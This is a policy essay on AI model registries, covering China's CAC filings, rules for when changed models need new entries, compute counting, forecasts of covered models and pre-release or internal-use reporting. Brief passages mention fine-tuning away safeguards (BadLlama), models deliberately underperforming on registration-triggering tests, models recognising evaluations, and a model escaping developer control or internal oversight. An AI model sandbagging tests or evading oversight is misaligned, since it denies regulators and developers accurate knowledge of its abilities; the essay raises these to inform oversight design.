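Under the Guangzhou guide, a company applies to the provincial office of the CAC with a security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off. Officials can presumably compare them to see what the model writes by itself and what the filters catch. If the provincial office isn't satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. The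 national CAC then carries out a review before the company gets a number.

It is less clear what an entry on this track represents. The CAC counts "services", but lawyers call the procedure a large-model filing, and the required public label includes the model's name. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), the totals equal neither the number of models nor the number of companies.

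The trigger is clearer. Article 2 of the measures excludes research and applications that a company does not offer to the public in China. A small public chatbot may therefore need a filing, while a far more capable model that stays inside its developer does not. (Developers that publish weights or license models abroad may face a separate export registration with the Ministry of Commerce, which Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed by October 2026.)

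### Applications that call a filed model

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model, usually through an API, registers the app with the CAC's local office. Officials mainly want to know who runs the app, which model it calls and what it does, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide to the rules. The Guangzhou guide exempts these applicants from submitting a security assessment report. But the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau wrote in December 2026 that these applicants must complete their own security assessment, so an operator could reasonably be unsure what to prepare.

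The lighter procedure applies only if the app uses the filed model largely unchanged. Writing prompts or connecting a database of company documents normally doesn't affect eligibility. An operator may need a full filing if it retrains the model so heavily that it now controls a separate one. Mondaq notes that no published rule specifies how much retraining that takes. An operator that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public will usually need a full filing too.

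Every app must then show the name of the model and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) repeats this requirement. If a filed model proved faulty, officials could in principle search the registrations for the apps that call it. The EU's database of high-risk systems would not allow such a search.

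### From an iPhone to Alibaba

In October 2026 internet users in China noticed that the official network-access records for several iPhones had gained three filing numbers. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) listed them:

- Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features
- Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024, for Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image and video generator
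- ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, for Tongyi Qianwen, the Alibaba model that foreign users know as Qwen

An iPhone 17 owner can use the phone's record to trace the product to an underlying model and find the companies behind both. The first number in the record leads to Apple Intelligence, one of seven on-phone AI services whose filings the authorities announced in July, as 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reported. The entry lists Apple's Shanghai technology company as the filer, 8 July 2026 as the completion date and Apple phones as the devices. The third number leads to Qianwen, which Alibaba has said will supply AI abilities to Apple Intelligence.

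The numbers don't show which requests go to Qianwen, or which version answers them. Qianwen's number ends in what looks like a date in September 2023, and Alibaba has released several generations of the model since then, so the entry seems to work more like an entry for a model family than for a single version. The CAC's notice recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Their developers probably released far more than one new version in those two months.

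### How the entries have multiplied

The CAC publishes running totals for services and applications. The 2024 figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April totals come from Mondaq, the August totals from ABC Color, and the latest totals from the CAC's notice.

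| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Applications per 100 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 35 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 58 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 61 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 66 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 77 |

Filings roughly quadrupled in under two years, and registrations grew ninefold. There are still fewer registered applications than filed services, which is odd because hundreds of businesses can build on one model.

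This is partly because an assistant that only a company's employees can use needs no registration, and partly because many operators haven't registered. The police bureau complained that many companies still believed the model developer's filing covered them, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*.

The pattern also varies between cities. Shanghai had registered 264 applications by 9 November 2026 (界面's *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)) but had 213 filed services two days later (财联社's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)). In January, Beijing had more than 200 filed models and 147 registered applications (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026)). Beijing then had about 30 per cent of the country's filed models, which may explain some of the difference.

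The algorithm filings are more numerous. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month. If that pace continued, the total would have passed 8,000 by October 2026. The 3,739 tools were about five times the number of generative services on file even eight months later. Listing tools instead of companies explains only some of that gap, since it made the list about 1.6 times as long. The algorithm filings also cover technology for business customers, much of which never goes through the harder procedure.

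### What outsiders have learned

Researchers have found the lists useful for studying the industry, even though each entry contains little information. For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a researcher put all the CAC's algorithm records into one spreadsheet. The filers included Huawei, iFlyTek, state laboratories, state media and government agencies. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used filing data to trace who was building what, where and when, and found that local governments were using money to compete for clusters of AI firms. No comparable study is possible for the United States because nobody has a full list of public AI products there.

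Readers can learn little from the entries about how capable or safe a model is. The lists of generative services give little more than a name, a company, a place and a date. They omit the model's size, its training compute and the results of the official tests. The dataset names that companies report for their algorithms also stay private.

The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful applications either. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 large models, about 45 per cent of which had completed a filing. Some of the others may have been stuck in testing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that perhaps never meant to offer them to the public. An outsider who can't find a model on the list doesn't know whether the authorities have held it up, its developer has ignored the rules, or it never needed a filing.

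### Action against unfiled services

App stores were enforcing the rules before the generative AI measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT, and told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). In 2025 the Shanghai office of the CAC directed 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove unfiled AI products and other violations. The platforms had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline by June, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

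A national campaign followed in April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象* reported that failure to file or register was the first of its seven initial targets. In the first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents (etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*). That figure covers all the targets, including weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material, so the number of unfiled products is unknown. Huawei added its check on filings during this campaign.

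Mondaq describes a case about whether a product needs its own entry when it uses a model that has already been filed. A company had added a question-and-answer feature to its product by calling such a model, and assumed that it didn't need one. Local inspectors disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure.

The police have also used the lists to decide whom to inspect. During 2026 they checked models and services that had already completed filing or registration, and found problems with training data at more than 60 per cent of the companies they inspected. More than 200 services did not comply with China's cybersecurity grading scheme. According to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the police bureau described filing as an entry procedure and warned companies not to treat it as proof of safety.

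### Approval, censorship and the choice of unit

Scholars have disagreed about whether the generative AI filing is a registration or a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the 2022 study, wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, much as a licensing authority would. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view. The CAC can test a product before its release and keep it offline, and although a company never formally fails, it can spend a long time in repeated rounds of testing and adjustment. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple's filing took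 nearly 13 months if the digits in its filing number record the date of its application.

This power probably explains much of the system's success in getting companies to file, because a company that wants Chinese users can hardly avoid filing. A government that copied the filing form but let unfiled products stay on sale should expect more companies not to file. The power also slows the system down. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and might require the full procedure only for high-risk models. A registry without compulsory tests would avoid most of that backlog.

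The system's political purpose affects what it covers more than the choice of unit does. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared national registries in 2024, concluded that China's was primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. Services must file if they can influence the public, the measures require them to uphold "core socialist values", and the lawyers expected the official tests to concentrate on content. A bank's private model for ranking loan applicants would probably not need to be filed, although the EU treats that use as high-risk. A government worried about biological weapons or unfair lending would need a different test for filing, whether it registered developers, models or deployments.

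The cross-references between entries depend much less on censorship or approval. An operator can name the model it uses and put the model's number on a product page without submitting a list of forbidden words. Officials elsewhere could ask for the model's name and number in a simple registration, as long as the number identified the model precisely enough to be useful after a fault.

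## When a changed model needs a new entry

A model can change while keeping the same name. Alibaba's Qianwen, for example, seems to have kept its 2023 filing number through several generations. A register of models therefore needs a rule for when a change requires a new entry.

GPT-3, the family that grew from eight models to at least fifty, posed this problem before the registers existed. McKernon and colleagues note that the original eight differed in their training data, and that the largest had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest. OpenAI released only some of them to the public. If GPT-3 had been a single entry with one figure for size, that figure would have been badly wrong for most of the family. With fifty entries, OpenAI would have filled in the same long form fifty times, often changing only a few lines.

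### What can change

Developers can change a model in several ways, so a register needs a rule about which changes require a new entry. A developer can easily identify an exact set of weights with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. But requiring a new entry whenever the string changes would be too strict. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the string but usually has little effect on the model's answers.

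In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This is how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into the conversational ChatGPT. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training but can greatly change how a model behaves. BadLlama describes using it to remove a model's safeguards.

A developer can also resume the original training with more data. It might release a saved copy of the weights, continue training, and release a later copy under another name. Both copies come from one continuous process, so the developer chooses where one model ends and the next begins. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, inferred from published training data that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably both doing this.

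Distillation creates a different problem. The developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may share no weights with the teacher and take little compute to train, yet it can acquire much of the teacher's ability. It is a new model if judged by its weights, but an official who saw only its low compute total would underestimate its ability.

Some changes to an AI product don't alter the weights of its models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, software that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI can adjust the router at any time without retraining either model. Users see one name, but an official investigating a bad answer would need to know which model wrote it.

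A developer can also let the same model compute for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most laws on frontier AI assume that developers get better models by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. By then, the leading companies were turning to longer reasoning at running time instead. A model that improves this way keeps the same weights, hash and training compute, so its entry would still identify it correctly, but the test results in the entry could be out of date.

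### Families and the 20 per cent rule

McKernon and colleagues take their solution from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register versions of a drug together if they share an active ingredient and differ only in dose. A version that enters the body by another route needs its own registration.

In the same way, a developer could register related models as versions of one family. The family's entry would give full details of the most capable version on each of four measures: size, total training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers. These could be four different versions. When the developer adds another version, the following rules apply:

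- If it exceeds the family's best on any measure by a set margin, for which they suggest 20 per cent, the developer makes a complete submission.
- If it reaches a set score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as 80 per cent on a test of self-replication, the developer also makes a complete submission.
- Otherwise, the developer reports only the new version's name.
- After a set time, for which they suggest three years from the initial registration, a new version needs a complete submission even if it has changed very little.
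- A version released more than two years after the initial registration must go into a new family.

If the periods in the last two rules both start with the family's first registration, the three-year limit has no effect, because the other rule already requires every new version to start a new family from a year before that limit.

The two-year limit is the better choice. There is a time limit because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, as in the estimates that McKernon and colleagues cite, a developer can get the effect of six to eight times as much compute after two years, and 16 to 23 times as much after three, without using any more. A name-only entry for a model that had changed that much would be very misleading.

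Developers would have an incentive to put all their models in one family so that they could fill in fewer forms. To discourage this, every version in a family would have to meet the requirements that apply to its most capable member. All versions would also need the same security measures, and they would have to be either all open or all closed. A company that put a harmless translation model in the same family as its most powerful model would have to guard both equally closely. This would discourage developers only if the law placed burdensome requirements on the most capable models, and the proposed register mostly leaves those requirements to later legislation.

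### Four steps of 19 per cent

The 20 per cent rule has a loophole. A new version must exceed the family's previous best by 20 per cent, but "previous best" could mean the version released just before it. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has made a complete submission for a model trained with 10^26 operations. Alder then releases four more versions, each trained with 19 per cent more compute than the last.

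| Version | Training compute | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last complete submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 × 10^26 | Complete submission | Complete submission |
| 2 | 1.19 × 10^26 | 19% more: name only | 19% more: name only |
| 3 | 1.42 × 10^26 | 19% more: name only | 42% more: complete submission |
| 4 | 1.69 × 10^26 | 19% more: name only | 19% more: name only |
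| 5 | 2.01 × 10^26 | 19% more: name only | 42% more: complete submission |

If officials compare each version only with the one before, Alder can roughly double its training compute over four versions, each using 19% more than the last, without a second complete submission. After fourteen such increases, the compute would be more than eleven times the original. A developer that released a version every month could reach that point in fourteen months, well within the two-year limit.

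Officials could repair the rule by using a fixed baseline, comparing each new version with the last one for which they had a complete submission, as in the right-hand column. The newest version could then never exceed the last fully described version by 20 per cent or more. In this example, Alder would have to make two extra submissions.

Developers would also have to check their entries twice a year. This might close the loophole even without a fixed baseline, but only if officials insisted that the full details always describe the family's current best version. Even then, the details could be six months out of date.

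### Modifications by other companies

Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 2 × 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk.

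Few companies that fine-tune a model will come close to this threshold, so most modified models won't have a provider of their own. That seems right for a shop that trains a model on its product catalogue. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, and a one-third test wouldn't cover a change as cheap as BadLlama's.

Small additions can also build up. If three companies in a row each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they receive, the total more than doubles (1.3^3 is about 2.2), even though none of them has added as much as a third. To catch this, officials would have to measure each addition against the first developer's total.

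The guidelines treat changes by the original provider differently. Everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large initial training run, including changes after release, counts as work on the same model. A provider could therefore fine-tune and re-release a model for years without creating a new one. The AI Accountability Lab was unsure whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna are separate models. Under the guidelines, the answer would depend on whether they came from the same initial run, and outsiders usually can't tell.

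California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but neither sets a percentage threshold for what counts. A large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough. The developer can then consider a model's abilities and safeguards as well as its compute, and the state can hold it to the test it published. However, two developers might classify the same change differently, so if a state built a model register on these definitions, a cautious company would have more entries than a careless one even if their models changed equally often.

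### Counting training compute

The 20 per cent rule, the one-third rule and most legal thresholds depend at least partly on a count of training compute, and reasonable people can disagree about that count by more than 20 per cent.

Suppose Alder uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. It has also used 2 × 10^25 operations to have an older model write practice problems, a kind of synthetic data. The new model exceeds New York's threshold only if the practice problems count, because they raise the total from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. The European Commission's guidelines count compute that a provider uses to generate synthetic data. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but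 not synthetic data.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, makes it harder to decide what to include in a model's training compute. If only the student's own training counts, a very capable model can have a tiny total. If all the teacher's training also counts, every student of a frontier model is classed as a frontier model, however small and weak it is. The student's developer may not know the teacher's total if it bought access to the teacher through another company's API.

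Suppose a training run fails after 4 × 10^25 operations and the developer restarts it from a copy saved at 3 × 10^25. The 10^25 operations in between had no effect on the final weights, which is a good reason to leave them out of the total. But an auditor who checked that total against the developer's records of chip use would find a discrepancy. The law should at least specify whether discarded work counts, so that auditors know what to expect.

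The number of operations also depends on what counts as one. Chips can do arithmetic faster with fewer digits, so Vladimir_Nesov's estimates distinguish between 8-bit and 16-bit operations. A threshold that treats them alike is simpler to apply, but two models with the same total may have been trained rather differently.

A model that kept learning while people used it would be hard to fit under any of these rules. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations and then spent 10^23 a day updating it, the total would take 200 days to grow by 20 per cent. If each day's update needed its own entry, the register would by then hold 200 entries for what users regarded as a single model. A legislature could instead ask for a monthly snapshot, with an earlier report if the model's test results changed sharply.

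### How many models would need an entry

As computing gets cheaper, more models pass any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, using a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI.

They first projected that the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast and the 6.3-fold growth seen in the database. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the next two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for instance, models at least a tenth the size of the largest had used about 90 per cent of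 training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, including the share of each year's training compute that went to the largest model.

The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by each date, with the range that contained 90 per cent of the results.

| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
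| 10^26 operations | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 operations | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their range. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the check is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. They warn that the database leaves out less prominent models, so their central estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. However, some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States.

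Officials could manage a register of this size, since even 306 models is about a quarter of the number of generative AI services that China had on file in October 2026. But the forecast doesn't count modified versions. If each of the 81 models expected above 10^26 operations had as many variants as GPT-3, the register would need to cover about 4,000 versions. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would only double the number of models, so the register's length depends more on the rule for versions than on the choice between those two thresholds.

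A legislature could keep the number of new entries steadier with a moving threshold. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. Such a rule suits a government that wants to follow the frontier better than one worried about biological weapons, because a new model that could help to make such weapons might escape registration if another company had trained something much bigger. Officials would also have to announce the current threshold, because developers often keep the size of their largest training runs secret from rivals.

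### Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026, evidence emerged that fixed thresholds may miss important models. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on how the company's models had improved in pretraining. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. backslashN relayed a clarification that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training.

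Anthropic has not said which models were above the threshold. Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably weren't. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, but lowered the estimate after the disclosure. Kumar and Manning also relied on estimates of training compute, so their forecast for 10^26 may be too high if other developers' models have needed less than outsiders thought. But one company's statement isn't enough to refute the forecast.

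The same statement affects the various registers very differently.

| Register | What it would show about Claude models under 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| Models, with 10^26 operations as the only trigger | Nothing |
| Models, with the four triggers of McKernon and colleagues | Full details if a model met one of the other three triggers |
| The EU's list of models with systemic risk | The models above 10^25 operations, and any others the Commission designated |
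| New York's register of developers | Anthropic's name, as long as it had trained or begun to train one model above 10^26, but no models |
| Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Anthropic's name if it spent that much, but no models unless the law also asked for a list |
| The EU's database of high-risk systems | Systems built on Claude, but not the fact that they used it |

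New York's register is the least affected of those that use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the state's transparency reports also cover only frontier models. Anthropic could therefore stay on the register without being legally required to report on most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

McKernon and colleagues' fourth trigger, the lower threshold for models with dangerous abilities, might bring many of these models back, because general-purpose models that write software well may also be able to help with cyberattacks. But officials would depend on somebody testing for this ability and on the developer reporting the result.

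A government could also lower its main threshold to 10^25, as the EU has done. In Kumar and Manning's central forecast, this would have raised the number of models covered by the end of 2026 from 24 to 77. It would restore the Claude models that fell between the two thresholds, but might not restore those that used far less than 10^26.

### Capability as the test

Governments could instead require registration based on what a model can do. McKernon and colleagues would prefer this, but chose compute, data and size because they thought capability tests weren't good enough in 2024.

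Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers already specify dangerous capabilities in advance and link the results of such tests to release decisions. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A register could require a complete submission when the increase passed a set level.

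To measure general ability, officials could use a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Figures from Kaplan's article, as reported by IT之家, show what this could add by comparing scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
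|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so an official who looks only at pretraining could miss a large change. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pretraining losses, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, but o3 had a much higher capability score than both. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost equal losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

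The 20 per cent rule would not work with this index. o3 scored only 17 per cent higher than GPT-4o, so a developer could have reported it with a name alone. The index has no natural zero, so percentages of it mean little. A rule would have to use a fixed number of points, and the number couldn't be very small. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the uncertainty is similar for other models, a three-point rise, like that from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6, might be due to chance.

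Tests with a maximum score have another problem. Once a model scores above 83.3 per cent, no later version can beat it by 20 per cent, because the result would be more than 100. Some tests have already reached their limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a successor could work for 40 hours, the same test might not show the difference. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests that testers could use unsolved problems, which would at least be harder to exhaust.

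A score also depends on how people run the test. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for ordinary testing and for testing with better tools, prompts and supporting software, because these can raise a model's results. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the same weights need an entry. If someone found a better set-up a year after release, the model could cross the threshold without having changed. A new submission would then be useful, because people could do more with the model, but the rule would have to specify who is responsible for noticing that it had crossed the threshold.

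Developers might also manipulate a capability score, for instance by training a model to do slightly worse on the tests that trigger registration. According to IT之家, Kaplan raised a similar concern about pretraining loss, warning that it would become easier to manipulate if it were used as a limit. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, has argued that governance based on capabilities needs accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

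Despite its faults, training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and the total doesn't depend on who runs a test. A register could therefore use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models to list, and ask for little more than the name, hash and parent model of each released version. It could require a complete submission when compute or data had grown by 20 per cent since the last complete submission, when a capability score had risen by a set number of points, or when the developer had weakened a safeguard. Software could produce most of the short entries automatically, so registering even 4,000 versions need not take much work. The register would still miss many altered copies of open-weight models, because someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model is unlikely to report it.

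## What a registry sees before release and inside the company

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. During that time, the model may write the company's code, help with its research or take part in security tests. Officials can learn about the model from a registry at this stage only if the law requires developers to register models used internally.

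### Four moments to register

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, decides in January to train a new model, starts training in March, lets its engineers use the model from July and releases it in November. A legislature could require a registry entry at any of these points, and Alder could accurately fill in more of the form at each later one.

| Moment | What Alder can report | What nobody knows yet |
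|---|---|---|
| Planned training (January) | Intended start date, computing power and security measures | Whether the training will go ahead, or work |
| Start of training (March) | Hardware in use, basic design, first training data, who can reach the weights | Total training compute and the model's abilities |
| Internal use (July) | The weights in use, compute so far, first test results, which staff use the model and with what tools | Later training, final safeguards, whether Alder will release it |
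| Release (November) | Final version, total compute, full test results, terms of use | What customers will do with it |

If registration is due only at release, officials first hear of the model ten months after Alder planned it and four months after its engineers started using it.

A developer register can start earliest. In New York, a company with enough revenue must register when it begins to train its first frontier model. But Alder's entry would be the same in January and November. A deployment register usually starts last, because no one can describe a system until it has an operator and a purpose. A law could treat the engineers' use as a deployment with Alder as the operator, but the EU's list of high-risk uses, for example, doesn't include AI research. A model register could start at any of the four moments, so its supporters have had to choose one.

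### Why McKernon and colleagues chose release

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before the public gets access to a model, directly or through an API. They accept that registering it earlier would give officials more time to study it. But the developer couldn't yet report the results of tests it hadn't run, or the compute for fine-tuning it hadn't done. Developers would also have to register many models that the public never sees, such as some of the GPT-3 family. And release makes a model much more dangerous, because far more people can then attack it or find harmful uses that its developer didn't foresee.

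Other industries often require registration before release. In the United States, a company must register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacturing begins, and nuclear facilities must register from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues conclude that registration should come before a product can harm the public. Registering a model at release is rather late by that standard, since they concede that a model could do harm earlier. Its developer might lose control of it during testing, or somebody might leak or steal the weights.

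They therefore want governments to see into development eventually, but think this would take much more public infrastructure, and more cooperation from developers, than registration at release. Registration at release was a sensible place to start in 2024, but it leaves officials little time to react, because a developer could file the day before release and still comply.

### The American plan to look six months ahead

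President Biden's 2023 executive order had already gone further, requiring the Commerce Department to collect information continually from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. By September major developers and computing providers had sent their first answers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce proposes new reporting requirement for advanced AI developers*.

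That month the bureau proposed a rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would have to email the bureau if it planned, within six months, to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

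- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done about them
- anything else that bore on safety or national security

The cluster test would have given officials some warning even before a company had chosen a model to train. It applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Training is much slower than that in practice, but such a cluster could still perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

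Companies would have filed these reports about their activities rather than about themselves. Because a training run produces a model, the reports would have resembled a model register that began before the model existed. Companies would have filed them whether or not they planned to release the model.

The amount of warning depended on when a developer decided to train and when it started, because notices were due only on the 15th of January, April, July and October. If Alder decided in early January to start training in March, its 15 January notice would come at least six weeks before training began. If it decided on 16 April to start on 1 May, its first notice would be due on 15 July, after more than ten weeks of training, and the detailed answers might not arrive until the middle of August.

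McKernon and colleagues objected that quarterly reports would put developers under constant administrative pressure and reveal little about safety that less frequent updates would miss. The complaint about administrative pressure seems overstated. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split evenly, that is about 333 hours per company, or roughly two months' work for one person. A company with nothing new to report could say so.

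The rule never took effect, so it is harder to judge whether officials would have learned much from it. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he halted both the proposed rulemaking and the requirement to give the government safety test results. Even if the rule had survived, its threshold might have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

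### Previews without a register

The Trump administration later sought early access to models by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

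The executive order of June 2026 went further with its voluntary 30-day previews. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that officials had earlier considered 90 days and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

Officials who can test a model learn more than they could from a form, and they can also affect its release. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch in June and, at their request, first offered it only to a small group of partners, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). But the order's 30 days count back from a release, so it sets no date for officials to see a model that a developer intends to keep for its own staff.

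### Quarterly summaries of internal use

California and New York have tried to cover models that stay inside the company. Under both states' laws, a large frontier developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of "catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The New York State Senate's text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For instance, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

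The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer sets that schedule and informs the state in writing, according to the statute quoted on the California Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In New York, the office in charge must agree to the schedule.

Neither law requires the summary to give a model's name or any other identifier. A developer could write one summary covering all its internal models, or describe one model in March and another in June without making clear that they were different. Officials could ask, and a careful company would probably tell them anyway. But officials couldn't use the summaries alone to list a company's models or match them from one quarter to the next.

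The summaries may also leave out a lot. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that rarely assesses its models will have little to send. But its published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the state can penalise the company for not following the framework. Under California's law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, these risks include a model getting round internal oversight. The framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but New York's list of definitions doesn't specify how much use counts as extensive.

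The public won't see the summaries. An earlier version of California's bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models, but the legislature changed this to confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York must limit access to authorised staff, although it may pass the summaries to other government bodies.

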